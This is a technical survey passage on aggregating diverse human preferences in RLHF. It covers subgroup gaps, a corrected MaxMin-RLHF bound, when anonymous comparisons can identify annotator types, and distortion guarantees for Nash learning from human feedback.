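The constant is the part of the loss that no single policy can avoid. In the example it is 0.264, and pooling adds only 0.004. In the summary-length example of Shirali and colleagues, where the pooled reward puts the responses in the wrong order, the unavoidable part is 1.60 at λ = 0.1 and pooling adds 0.08. In both populations, learning the average reward correctly would recover little, because nearly all of the loss comes from giving people with conflicting preferences the same policy.

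### The MaxMin-RLHF theorem

The best-known impossibility result on this subject is due to Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They consider unlimited pooled data and rewards that are linear in features of length at most D. Let θ be the weights of the pooled reward and θ_u those of type u. They measure how much two types differ by the total variation distance, which for a choice between two responses is simply the difference between the types' choice rates. For a type u and some other type j, define

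ε = (distance from u to j) − (largest distance from any type other than u to j).

With two types, ε is just the distance between them. Lemma 1 of the paper is a lower bound on the error in the reward weights:

‖θ − θ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − w_u) / (4D).

Theorem 1 turns this into a lower bound on the subgroup gap:

gap of u ≥ κ · ε(1 − w_u) / (64 λ² L D²).

Here κ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, and L is 1/c, where c is the smallest probability that the policies give to any response. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a type does worse the more distinctive it is and the smaller its share of the population.

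That conclusion fits the example. If the minority shrinks from 20% to 10%, its gap grows from 1.00 to 1.24, and the gap cannot exceed 1.52. But the proof needs stronger assumptions than the statement suggests, and its last step contains an error.

### Checking the proof

The proof of the lemma assumes that the fitted reward reproduces the pooled choice rate on every pair. This holds only if the mixture of types is itself a Bradley–Terry model, which it usually isn't. Otherwise, one has to subtract the error of the fit from the bound, which may leave a bound that is zero or negative.

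For two types with linear rewards, a weaker conclusion survives misspecification. Suppose that the pooled weights equalled θ_u, and write z for the difference in features between the two responses in a pair. The condition for a minimum of the loss would then imply that the average of

(θ_u·z − θ_v·z) · (σ(θ_u·z) − σ(θ_v·z))

over the compared pairs is zero. The logistic curve is increasing, so no term in this average can be negative, and every term would have to be zero. The pooled reward therefore can't match one type exactly unless the two types agree on every pair in the data.

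With more than two types, the lemma also requires ε to be positive, which means that u must be the single furthest type from some other type. This condition is needed because a small share does not by itself put a type at a disadvantage. Suppose that three types choose a over b 88%, 50% and 12% of the time and make up 49.5%, 1% and 49.5% of the population. The pooled rate is 50%, so with a uniform reference policy the pooled policy is exactly what the middle type wants, even though that type is only 1% of the population.

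An exact relation makes this clearer. For any pair,

pooled rate − u's rate = (1 − w_u) · (everyone else's average rate − u's rate).

The distance that matters is between a type and the average of the others, and no type has to be uniquely distant. The paper's proof identifies the "minority" by this distance alone, so a type with 90% of the population could qualify.

The proof of the theorem has further problems. It first bounds the gap from below by half the squared distance between the two policies, omitting a factor of λ. When it then moves from probabilities to their logarithms, it divides by L where it should divide by L². Next it replaces the difference in log-probabilities with the difference in rewards divided by λ, omitting the normalising terms log Z. Those terms matter because adding a constant to every reward changes the reward difference without changing either policy.

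The most consequential error is at the end of the proof. The bound there contains ‖θ − θ_u‖², so the lemma should contribute ε²(1 − w_u)², but Chakraborty and colleagues insert ε(1 − w_u). Since ε(1 − w_u) is at most 1, squaring makes it smaller, so the published bound is stronger than the argument supports.

The published bound is false when types differ only slightly. One counterexample has two equally common types, with reward differences of +0.01 and −0.01 between two responses. The responses have features of +1/2 and −1/2, λ = 1, and the reference policy is uniform. The pooled data split exactly 50–50, so every assumption holds. Each type's true gap is 0.0000125, but the theorem's lower bound is 0.000039. The gap shrinks with the square of the disagreement, so a bound proportional to ε must eventually exceed it.

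### What survives

The identity leads to a corrected theorem. Let r̂ be the pooled reward, and let π be the policy that is optimal for it. Define A(r) as λ log Σ_a π_ref(a|x)·exp(r(x,a)/λ), the best achievable value of the objective under reward r. Type u's gap is then

A(r_u) − A(r̂) − (average of r_u − r̂ under π).

This is the error made by approximating A with a straight line at r̂. By Taylor's theorem, the error is half the second derivative of A at some point between r̂ and r_u, and that derivative is a variance divided by λ. Hence

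gap of u = Var(r_u − r̂) / (2λ),

where the variance is over responses drawn from the best policy for some reward on the line between r̂ and r_u. Adding a constant to a reward leaves the variance unchanged, so the problem with the normalising terms disappears.

Combining this with Lemma 1, still under the lemma's assumptions, gives for each prompt

gap of u ≥ κ · ε²(1 − w_u)² / (32 λ L D²),

with κ now computed after subtracting the average feature vector from every response's features. The main message of the original theorem is intact: a sufficiently distinctive type has a positive gap that no amount of pooled data removes. As a measurement the bound is of little use. For the minority in the 80–20 example it guarantees a gap of 0.003, when the true gap is 1.00. Anyone with estimates of the types' rewards should use the identity instead.

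### One reward and one policy

Chakraborty and colleagues interpret their theorem as showing that RLHF with a single reward cannot align a model with diverse preferences. The theorem concerns the reward that comes from fitting pooled data, and other single rewards can do better. Take any policy π that gives every response a positive probability, and set

r(x,a) = λ · log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)).

Substituting this into the formula for the best policy gives back π, so every such policy is optimal for some scalar reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* uses this fact to avoid training a reward model. Its first theorem shows that writing rewards in this form loses no generality, because rewards that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt lead to the same policy.

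In the 80–20 example, the policy that minimises the largest gap is also optimal for a scalar reward that scores a and b equally. The same holds for the policy that Chakraborty and colleagues recommend as an alternative, which maximises the value for the worst-off type. A scalar reward can therefore represent any compromise between the types, but maximum likelihood on pooled comparisons does not select the desired one.

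Such a reward can exist without being a good description of what anyone values. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) makes a related point about a method that trains on rankings built from several scoring programs. At each stage of training, the current policy is optimal for an implicit scalar reward, but that reward changes with the policy, so the method doesn't maximise any fixed score.

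It also does not select the best policy for the average reward. It would if the pooled choice rate were the logistic function of the average reward difference, as Shirali and colleagues show for Direct Preference Optimization. In the 80–20 example, that function gives 76.9%, but the pooled rate is 72.8%.

Requiring one policy for everyone is much more restrictive, because fitting more rewards does not lower the limit of 0.434. To reach a zero gap for both types, the policy must receive some information about the user, such as a group label. One reward function can still be enough to train this policy if the function takes the same information as input.

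### The 2024 experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested pooled training on GPT-2, a small language model, using IMDb film reviews and two simulated groups of annotators. The majority, with 80% of the data, preferred positive reviews, and the minority preferred short ones. The model trained on the pooled reward wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

The experiment shows that pooled training can neglect a minority even when a good compromise exists. A single policy trained for the worst-off group produced reviews that were both positive and short, so the experiment doesn't support the paper's claim that no single policy can serve everyone.

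A second set of experiments used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. One group preferred answers that a primary-school pupil could follow, and the other preferred answers that only a PhD student in the field would understand. The experiments varied the ratio of the two groups in the training data and measured how often the pooled reward predicted each group's choices. The last column below reweights the results by each group's share of the training users.

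| Majority : minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Equal-weight average | Weighted by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 2 : 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6 : 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10 : 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

Most of the minority's loss occurs between 1:1 and 2:1, even though the minority is still a third of the users at 2:1. At 10:1, the reward predicts the minority's choices worse than a coin toss. A developer who tested the reward on a representative sample would see almost no sign of this, because overall accuracy is the same at 10:1 as at 1:1.

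The language models trained on these rewards showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 compared their answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B. By the second group's criterion, the trained model won 52% of comparisons at 1:1 and 45% at 10:1. For two other pairs of opposed groups, one differing over length and one over friendliness, the final figures were 46% and 45%. With only 50 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so none is conclusive alone. All three final figures are below 50%, which would mean training made the model worse for the minority, as in the 80–20 example.

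### Newer models and real annotators

Tests on newer models with simulated users still find large differences between subgroups. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, fitted a pooled Bradley–Terry reward with Qwen3-4B. In one test, 500 simulated users each preferred one of five styles of answer: 60% preferred the academic style, 25% the business style, and 5% each of the other three. The pooled reward predicted 78.8% of the choices made by the two larger groups and 31.5% of those made by the three smaller ones.

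The design of the test explains much of that difference. Each comparison paired the user's favourite style with one of the other four, chosen at random. A reward that ranked the styles by popularity would score 93% for the majority and 25% for the minority. In a second test, on the Personal-LLM dataset, users differed in how they weighted the scores of ten existing reward models. The minority was the 15% of users whose preferences the others shared least. The difference was smaller in this test, with 87.9% for the majority and 56.7% for the minority.

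The five-style test also shows that one reward model can serve several types of user if it receives the user's identity as an input. Adding this input raised minority accuracy from 31.5% to 69.7% and left majority accuracy almost unchanged at 78.4%. With two other personalised methods, minority accuracy stayed at 31% and 34%, so a user-dependent input does not guarantee the improvement.

Real annotators may disagree less than simulated ones. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using reward models based on LLaMA-2-7B. In its version of Personal-LLM, with eight simulated users, one user agreed with the majority vote on only 33% of pairs, and the pooled reward failed to capture that user's preferences. The five most active human annotators in a dataset of Reddit summaries each agreed with the majority vote on 81% to 87% of pairs, and most of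 the personalised methods did about as well for them as the pooled reward.

Those agreement rates are less reassuring than they look. If each person's own vote counted towards the majority, five people answering at random would each agree with it 69% of the time on average. At least one annotator dissented on 49% of the pairs. Five prolific annotators judging summaries are also a narrow sample of the people who use language models.

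PRISM is a broader dataset of conversations rated by 1,500 people in 75 countries. *PEBS* (2026) describes a pooled reward model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, that correctly predicted 64% of the choices made by 278 PRISM participants who were left out of its training data. A model with one-fourteenth as many parameters scored only about three percentage points lower, so model size is evidently not the main obstacle. But overall accuracy doesn't distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency in each person's choices, and it doesn't show how accurate the model is for any subgroup.

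*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservative participants rated them 27.9% higher for emotional awareness than liberal participants did. Models fine-tuned on different groups' preferences behaved differently. The rating differences alone do not imply a subgroup gap, because someone who scores every response higher by the same amount still ranks them in the same order.

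The most direct evidence from real annotators comes from *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026). The researchers trained pooled reward models based on Llama-3.2-1B on 25 overlapping subsets of the data. They kept each user's comparisons together so that they could test each comparison on models trained without that user's data. In the Community Alignment dataset, from which they used about 770 people's comparisons, accuracy on unseen comparisons was much lower for people with at most a secondary education. These users did not differ from the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, but nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment aimed at less educated people. The lower accuracy may therefore reflect how they were recruited as well as what they prefer.

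## When comparison data can reveal the annotator types

A developer who knows what each annotator type wants can calculate the subgroup gaps or train a policy for each type. If the comparisons are labelled by type, the developer can learn these preferences by fitting one reward per label. Whether anonymous comparisons are enough to learn them depends on how many responses the annotators compare, how many types there are, and how the types' preferences relate to one another.

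### One pair of responses

Suppose annotators compare only two responses, a and b. However many comparisons the developer collects, they give only one number, the share of choices in favour of a. That share is 48.8% for every population in this table.

| Population | Average reward of a minus that of b |
|---|---|
| 30% value a over b by 6, 70% value b over a by 1 | +1.1 |
| Everyone values b over a by 0.05 | −0.05 |
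| 30% value a over b by 20, 70% value b over a by 1.005 | +5.3 |

No method can rank a and b correctly by average reward in all these cases, because the data are identical. The logistic curve is almost flat at large reward differences. When the enthusiasts' difference rises from 6 to 20, the average rises by 4.2, but their choice rate rises only from 99.75% to nearly 100%. If choice rates were a linear function of reward differences, the pooled rate would give the average exactly. But a rate must stay between 0 and 1, so no choice rule can be linear over all possible differences.

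### Counting unknowns

Comparisons among more responses provide more equations. With m responses, each type has m−1 free rewards, and K−1 of the shares are free, which makes K(m−1) + K−1 = Km−1 unknowns. If annotators compare every pair, unlimited data provide m(m−1)/2 rates, so recovering the types requires

m(m−1)/2 ≥ Km − 1.

For two or more types, this fails at m = 2K and holds at m = 2K+1, with exactly one equation to spare.

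| Types | Minimum number of responses | Unknowns | Pairwise rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 20 | 21 |
| 4 | 9 | 35 | 36 |
| 10 | 21 | 209 | 210 |

With fewer responses, almost every population belongs to a continuous family of populations with the same rates. Even enough responses don't guarantee that the rates identify the population, because the equations are nonlinear and could have several solutions.

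### Two types and five responses

*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that two annotator types are generically identifiable if annotators compare every pair among at least five responses. This means that the pooled rates determine both types' rewards and shares, up to swapping the types' names, except for a set of populations with measure zero. A population drawn at random from a continuous distribution falls in that set with probability zero.

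The proof turns the problem into a system of polynomial equations. Let x_i and y_i be the exponentials of the two types' rewards for response i, and let w be the share of the type with rewards x. The pooled rates are

P(i ≻ j) = w · x_i/(x_i + x_j) + (1−w) · y_i/(y_i + y_j).

Multiplying out the denominators gives polynomial equations. The true population is always a solution, and so is the same population with the types' names swapped. The hard part is showing that there are no other solutions.

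Zhang and colleagues use a result from algebraic geometry for this. The number of solutions at one well-behaved setting of the parameters is an upper limit on the number at almost all settings. They therefore only had to check one population of annotators, and they chose one in which 30% have x = (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and the rest have y = (1, 8, 9, 3, 2). The computer algebra program Magma found exactly two solutions for this population.

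The setting has to be well behaved because solutions can go to infinity. For example, the equation (1 − tx)x = 0 has two solutions, x = 0 and x = 1/t, when t is nonzero, but only x = 0 when t = 0, so a check at t = 0 would give the wrong count. Zhang and colleagues compute which settings to avoid. For each response beyond the fifth, the added equations reduce to a linear system in that response's two unknown rewards, so the result extends to any larger number of responses.

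The theorem assumes that choices follow the logistic curve exactly and that the developer knows the rates without error. It also covers only two annotator types. Zhang and colleagues say their method could in principle handle more, but they leave that problem open.

### Opposite types and indifferent annotators

The exceptional set includes some populations that matter in practice. Take the earlier example in which 80% of annotators value a over b by 2 and 20% value b over a by 2, and suppose that the two types have exactly opposite rewards for all other responses too. Since σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), a pair with reward difference t for the majority has the pooled rate

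0.8 σ(t) + 0.2 (1 − σ(t)) = 0.6 σ(t) + 0.2.

Suppose instead that the majority type makes up 60% of annotators and the other 40% are indifferent between all responses. The pooled rate is 0.6 σ(t) + 0.4 × ½, the same as before. This holds for every pair, so comparing more responses doesn't help tell the two populations apart. In anonymous comparisons, a minority with opposite preferences looks exactly like a group twice its size that has no preferences or clicks at random.

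The pooled policy serves the opposed minority much worse than it serves the indifferent annotators. At λ = 1, the subgroup gap was 1.00 for the opposed minority and 0.11 for the indifferent annotators.

### Rankings and choices from three

Annotators can provide more information by ranking several responses. The usual model is Plackett–Luce, in which an annotator first picks a response with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then picks from the remaining responses in the same way until all are ranked. A ranking combines several comparisons by the same person, so it has some of the advantages of linked data even if the annotator is anonymous.

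*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) shows that full rankings of four responses always identify two distinct types. For K types, it proves that rankings of 2K−1 or fewer responses cannot identify every population. When m is at least 6, rankings of m responses identify up to ⌊(m−2)/2⌋! types, except for a set of populations of measure zero. Ten responses are therefore enough for 24 types. Pairwise comparisons of ten responses cannot identify more than four types, because the unknowns would outnumber the comparison probabilities.

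Zhao and colleagues point to a study that fitted four voting blocs to rankings of five candidates in an Irish election. Under their theorem, four blocs are too many for five candidates, so a different set of blocs might have explained the votes equally well.

Annotator types can sometimes be identified without complete rankings. According to *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019), two types over four or more responses are identifiable even if each annotator ranks only their top three. They are also identifiable from annotators' favourites in sets of two, three and four responses.

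Zhang and colleagues prove that choices from sets of three alone generically identify two types when there are at least four responses. Four responses form four sets of three, and each set provides two free choice rates, so there are eight equations for seven unknowns. Pairs of the same four responses provide only six equations. Zhang and colleagues also describe earlier work by Flavio Chierichetti, Ravi Kumar and Andrew Tomkins (2018), who studied two equally common types and assumed that the developer has choices from both pairs and sets of three.

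An example adapted from Zhang and colleagues shows how the third option helps. Everyone gives response c a reward of 0, and each population consists of two equally common types.

| Rewards of a and b for the two types | Rate for every pair | Share choosing c from a, b and c |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) and (−2, −2) | 50% | 42.5% |
| (2, −2) and (−2, 2) | 50% | 11.7% |

Every annotator in the population with rewards (2, 2) and (−2, −2) considers a and b equally good, while no annotator in the other population does. Pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish the two populations, but choices among all three alternatives can, because annotators who dislike both a and b prefer c.

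These results rely on a stronger assumption about behaviour, the Plackett–Luce model, in which adding an option never changes the relative odds of the others. Fang and colleagues note that critics often consider this too restrictive. Suppose a and b are equally good and the developer adds a paraphrase of a. Under the model, b's share of choices falls from a half to a third, although people might well treat both versions of a as one option. When generated responses are near-duplicates, this error in the choice model could be mistaken for a difference between annotator types.

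### Linear rewards across prompts

RLHF datasets often have only two responses per prompt, so the count of unknowns makes it impossible to identify types separately for each prompt. Linear rewards avoid this problem because the same weights apply to all prompts. If type u has weights θ_u, and z is the difference between the features of a and b, the pooled rate is

P(a ≻ b | x) = Σ_u w_u · σ(θ_u·z).

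Statisticians call this a mixture of logistic regressions. It has Kd + K−1 unknowns, or 8,193 for two types and 4,096 features, and this number doesn't grow with the number of prompts. Every new prompt can provide a new value of z, so the developer no longer needs five responses to any one prompt.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) studies this setting with one answer per annotator and allows the weights to have any distribution in the population. It shows that pairwise comparisons cannot identify this distribution. The proof uses the earlier case of two equally common types with opposite rewards, here with weights θ and −θ, where every pooled rate is 50% whatever θ is.

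Their conclusion that binary comparisons are "fundamentally insufficient" for learning diverse preferences, regardless of the size of the dataset, is too strong when the number of types is finite. Suppose that feature differences fill a region around zero, no type is indifferent to everything, and no two types are exact opposites. Logistic curves for weights that are neither equal nor opposite are linearly independent once we subtract ½ from each. Any other finite population with the same pooled rates must therefore contain at least the same share of every original type. Since those shares add up to 1, there is no other such population. The pooled rates therefore identify any finite number of types, except in special cases such as the one in the lemma.

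The failure is more general when the weights have a continuous distribution. Pairwise rates depend only on the difference between the density of annotators at θ and at −θ. If annotators occupy both a region of weights and its mirror image, adding or removing equal numbers in both doesn't change the rates. Many natural distributions, including the normal distribution, allow this.

Comparisons can distinguish the 80–20 population from the 60–40 one if the answers also differ in a quality that everyone values. Suppose that the two populations disagree about style as before, but everyone also values an accurate answer over an inaccurate one by 2. When both answers are equally accurate, both populations choose the majority's style 72.8% of the time. When only the answer in that style is accurate, it is chosen 88.6% of the time in the 80–20 population, where the minority is opposed, and 94.2% in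 the 60–40 population, where the minority is indifferent.

Chidambaram and colleagues propose asking each annotator to choose from three responses. They cite a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues, under which one such choice per annotator identifies the whole distribution of weights, even if that distribution is continuous. The theorem requires extreme weights to be rare enough that the distribution's moments determine it, each option's features to vary over a region containing zero, and the weights to be independent of the options shown. A finite collection of texts can only approximately satisfy the condition on features, and independence can fail when annotators write their own prompts.

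*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) similarly shows that pairwise comparisons cannot identify correlations in preferences, such as whether people who like one response also tend to like another. Best-of-three choices can identify them, and the paper provides an efficient estimator with finite-sample guarantees.

In a simulation by Chidambaram and colleagues, each user had one of three personalities and made one choice among phrases describing personality traits. Two of the personalities were exact opposites, and each accounted for 30% of users. The algorithm alternated between estimating each user's type and training a policy for each type.

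| Training method | Accuracy for one opposite | Accuracy for the other | Accuracy for the third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, no types | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Types from choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Types from choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Known types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Adding a third option raised accuracy for the opposite personalities by 7 and 3 percentage points. Accuracy was still almost 20 points lower than with known types, even though choices among three options should identify the types in this case.

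### Why identifiable types can still be hard to recover

Even when similar types are identifiable from unlimited data, telling them apart can take an impractical number of comparisons. Suppose that two equally common types both prefer a to b and b to c. For one type both reward differences are 1+δ, and for the other they are 1−δ. A single reward that fits the a–b and b–c rates then overestimates how often annotators choose a over c. The last column below shows how many comparisons of a with c it takes for that error to reach two standard errors, if the other two rates are already known.

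| δ | Actual rate of a over c | Rate under a single reward | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.1% | 83.3% | 90 |
| 0.5 | 84.2% | 86.9% | 740 |
| 0.25 | 87.1% | 87.8% | 9,400 |

For small δ, the error shrinks like δ², so detecting that there is more than one type takes about 16 times as much data when δ is halved. Estimating the types is harder, because two common types that differ slightly have nearly the same effect on the rates as a common type and a rarer, more distant one. Distinguishing these cases depends on effects of order δ³, so halving δ requires about 64 times as much data.

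Rare types are hard to detect because they have little effect on pooled rates. A type that makes up 1% of the population can change a pooled rate by at most one percentage point. When the pooled rate is near 50%, it takes about 10,000 comparisons of a single pair for one point to equal two standard errors. About 100 of those comparisons come from the rare type. If each annotator's type were labeled, those 100 comparisons would be enough to estimate the rare type's own rate with a standard error of at most 5 points.

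Zhang and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can recover the types with a reasonable amount of data and computation. Methods for grouping annotators usually avoid this problem by using several comparisons from each person.

### Learning only the average

A developer who plans to release one policy may need only the average reward, but Shirali and colleagues prove that even the average cannot be learned from anonymous data. Their result applies to two or more responses, two or more types, and any continuous choice model. Siththaranjan and colleagues had proved a version for annotators who make no errors, and Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang extended that version to the Bradley–Terry model.

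This result is compatible with the theorem about five responses. Anyone who knows the types' rewards and shares can calculate the average, but generic identifiability allows exceptions and assumes unlimited data. A method that must work for every population has a harder task. For example, suppose we want to distinguish the population from the beginning of the section, in which 30% value a over b by 6 and 70% value b over a by 1, from the one in which everyone slightly prefers b. If we bring the total to five by adding three responses that everyone values at least 20 below both a and b, then a and b lose to the new responses less than once in 480 million comparisons. An ordinary dataset therefore contains no more useful information than before, and the same is true of a dataset of any given size if the added responses are bad enough.

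Shirali and colleagues also show that anonymous data are insufficient even to estimate how much the difference in reward between two responses varies across types. This result covers M-estimators, which are methods, such as maximum likelihood, that minimise a loss summed over the data.

When rewards are linear, comparisons of similar responses provide information about very different ones. For small z, the logistic curve is nearly straight, and the slope of the pooled rate at z = 0 is a quarter of the average weight vector. Suppose there is one feature, and 30% of annotators give it a weight of 6 while 70% give it a weight of −1. At z = 1 they choose response a 48.8% of the time, but at z = 0.1 they choose it 52.6% of the time. Multiplying the excess over 50% at z = 0.1 by 4 and dividing by z gives an estimate of 1.05, close to the true average of 1.1.

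Distinguishing 52.6% from 50% at two standard errors takes about 1,450 comparisons. The method also requires the reward to remain linear for nearly identical responses, where annotators are least likely to have a real preference.

Repeated questions can reveal the average without linear rewards or a limited number of types. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, assume that each annotator judges the same pair several times and answers independently each time. If the annotator chooses a with probability p, the difference in reward is

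log(p/(1−p)) = Σ_k (p^k − (1−p)^k)/k, with k running from 1 to infinity.

One answer provides an unbiased estimate of the first term, so single comparisons reveal only the pooled rate. With t answers, the developer can estimate the sum of the first t terms. For the 30–70 population, the estimate of the average reward difference has the following expected values.

| Answers per annotator | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Unlimited |
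|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected estimate | −0.025 | −0.025 | 0.031 | 0.177 | 1.1 |

The estimate has the correct sign with five answers but is still far too small with ten, because someone with a reward difference of 6 almost never chooses b. Aiyer and Shao prove that a number of repeats proportional to log(1/Δ) is necessary and sufficient to rank by average reward, where Δ is the smallest gap between two average rewards. The constant depends on how large reward differences can be. Fitting each annotator's reward within its allowed range and then averaging requires far more repeats, on the order of 1/Δ², because the limits on the range bias the estimates.

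Few existing datasets meet this requirement. Aiyer and Shao cite January 2024 data from LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, in which 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes. That is fewer than three votes per user on average, and a user's votes may not concern the same pair. People may also remember their previous answers, which would make repeated comparisons less informative than the theory assumes.

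### Disagreement and hidden ties

Annotators who must choose one of two responses may consider them equally good or want to choose neither. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, ask when data can distinguish such hidden ties from lasting disagreement between people. They assume that an annotator without a preference is equally likely to pick either response, but they do not assume the Bradley–Terry model.

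For one pair, count a choice of a as +1 and a choice of b as −1. The average answer, μ, measures the overall preference. Lasting disagreement, τ, is the variance between annotators' personal average answers. The share of hidden ties is α. Anonymous choices determine μ but are compatible with every τ and α that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

If choices split evenly, everyone may be answering inconsistently, half the annotators may firmly prefer one response and half the other, or everyone may consider the responses equal. In the 80–20 example, μ is 0.46, so hidden ties could make up from 0% to 54% of the answers.

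Asking the same annotator to judge the same comparison twice identifies τ. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the rate at which two different annotators disagree exceeds, by exactly τ/2, the rate at which one annotator contradicts themselves. The rates for the populations that earlier produced identical data are as follows.

| Population | Two people disagree | One person gives different answers |
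|---|---|---|
| 80% prefer a, 20% have the opposite preference | 40% | 21% |
| 60% prefer a, 40% are indifferent | 40% | 33% |

Repeats therefore distinguish an opposed minority from an indifferent group, but they cannot show whether the indifferent group considers the responses equally good or is answering carelessly. Letting annotators declare a tie or abstain identifies α, provided that they use the option honestly. Saravanan and colleagues prove that it takes both repeats and abstentions to determine all three quantities.

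The paper also calculates how much data is enough to decide whether τ and α are above or below chosen thresholds. If both are 0.1 away from their thresholds, the guarantee requires about 61,300 ordinary choices, 15,300 repeated ones and 960 with an option to abstain for 95% confidence on one pair. These worst-case numbers appear very cautious, since 512 ordinary choices per pair and at most 64 of each other kind were enough in the paper's simulations to reliably distinguish between lasting disagreement, hidden ties and noise.

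## What can be guaranteed from one comparison per annotator

If each annotator judges a single pair of responses and the developer knows nothing else about the annotators, the data do not determine even the average reward. The developer can still train a policy whose average utility is guaranteed to be within a known factor of the best achievable. That factor is close to 1 when annotators choose noisily and grows as they become more consistent. If the developer also knows which groups people belong to, a similar guarantee holds for every group at once.

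### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this factor distortion. Fix a prompt, and let r_u(a) be the utility of response a to type u, on a scale from 0 to 1. An annotator of type u chooses a over b with probability σ(β(r_u(a) − r_u(b))). The average utility of a response is V(a) = Σ_u w_u r_u(a), and V(π) is the average of V(a) over responses drawn from π. The distortion of a training method is the largest value, over all populations, of

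V(best policy) / V(learned policy)

with unlimited data. A method with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the best average utility. If the learned policy has to satisfy a KL limit, KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ρ, then so does the best policy it competes with.

Because utilities lie between 0 and 1, β is the largest reward gap an annotator can have between two responses. At β = 5, for example, an annotator chooses a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 99.3% of the time.

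Comparisons alone cannot justify this ratio, because raising all of a person's utilities by 0.1 brings it closer to 1 without changing any of their choices. The definition therefore assumes that a response with utility 0 has no value and that the scale means the same thing for everyone.

Voting theorists had already studied distortion for voters who make no errors. In that setting, the Borda rule has infinite distortion, and even the best randomised rules have distortion that grows at least as fast as √m. Errors make better guarantees possible because they carry some information about how strongly people feel, as in the compromise example of Zhong and colleagues.

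### A linear bound on preference rates

The guarantee rests on bounding the logistic curve with straight lines. Let L = 1/4, the slope of the curve at zero, and let ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β, the slope of the line from the curve's midpoint to its value at the largest possible gap. For every pair of responses,

P(a ≻ b) − ½ ≤ β · (L · V(a) − ℓ · V(b)).

To prove this, take one type and write d for r_u(a) − r_u(b). If d is positive, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, so the type's choice rate exceeds ½ by at most βLd. If d is negative, the curve lies below the line with slope ℓ, so the excess is at most βℓd. Since L is at least ℓ and utilities are never negative, both bounds are at most β(L · r_u(a) − ℓ · r_u(b)). Averaging over types gives the inequality.

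The ratio of the two slopes measures how far the curve departs from a straight line:

D = L/ℓ = (β/2) · (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1).

It is about 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5, and for large β it is close to β/2.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the pooled reward with a game in which two policies respond to the same prompt. A policy's payoff is the chance that a random annotator prefers its response, minus the chance that they prefer the other. NLHF selects the policy with the highest payoff against its strongest opponent. The game is symmetric, so this worst-case payoff is zero, and no permitted policy beats the selected one on average.

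With no KL limit, NLHF always gives the response that wins a majority against every other, if there is one. If instead a beats b, b beats c and c beats a by equal margins, it gives each of them a third of the time.

NLHF has a distortion of at most D, and the proof is short. Let π be the policy that NLHF selects and π⋆ the permitted policy with the highest average utility. Draw a from π and b from π⋆. Since π⋆ does not beat π, the average of P(a ≻ b) − ½ is at least zero. The linear bound then gives

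0 ≤ β · (L · V(π) − ℓ · V(π⋆)),

so V(π⋆)/V(π) is at most L/ℓ = D.

This argument holds however the developer samples pairs, provided that every pair appears often enough to estimate its rate. It also holds for any KL limit. If the developer uses a KL penalty instead, the guarantee holds against every policy that is no further from the reference policy than the learned one. With N annotators, estimating the rates lowers the guaranteed average utility by an amount of order (1/(β·q_min)) · √(log(mN)/N), plus a term that shrinks faster. Here q_min is the least frequent response's share of the sampled responses.

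NLHF can miss the best response in some populations despite its worst-case guarantee. In the summary-length example of Shirali and colleagues, the medium summary has the lowest average reward but narrowly beats each of the others in pairwise comparisons. Without a KL limit, NLHF always gives the medium summary, while the best summary has 1.33 times its average utility. When the utilities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the example corresponds to β = 4, for which the guarantee is a factor of 2.07.

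### Why no method can do better

Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee less than D from one comparison per annotator. They do this by constructing populations in which every pooled rate is 50%. For β = 5, one such population has 100 responses, one of which is special.

| Share of annotators | Utility of the special response | Utility of every other response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.9% | 1 | 0 |
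| 80.1% | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.199 | 0.080 |

The minority chooses the special response over another 99.3% of the time and the majority does so 37.8% of the time, which averages to 50% across the population. (The paper's appendix misprints the majority's share. The values here are those that make the rates equal.) Comparisons among the other responses also split 50-50.

The data therefore look the same whichever response is special. Any method must give some response at most 1% of the time, and if that response is the special one, the best average utility is at least 2.45 times the method's. Reducing the 0.1 towards zero, shrinking the minority correspondingly, and adding more responses raises this factor to 2.53.

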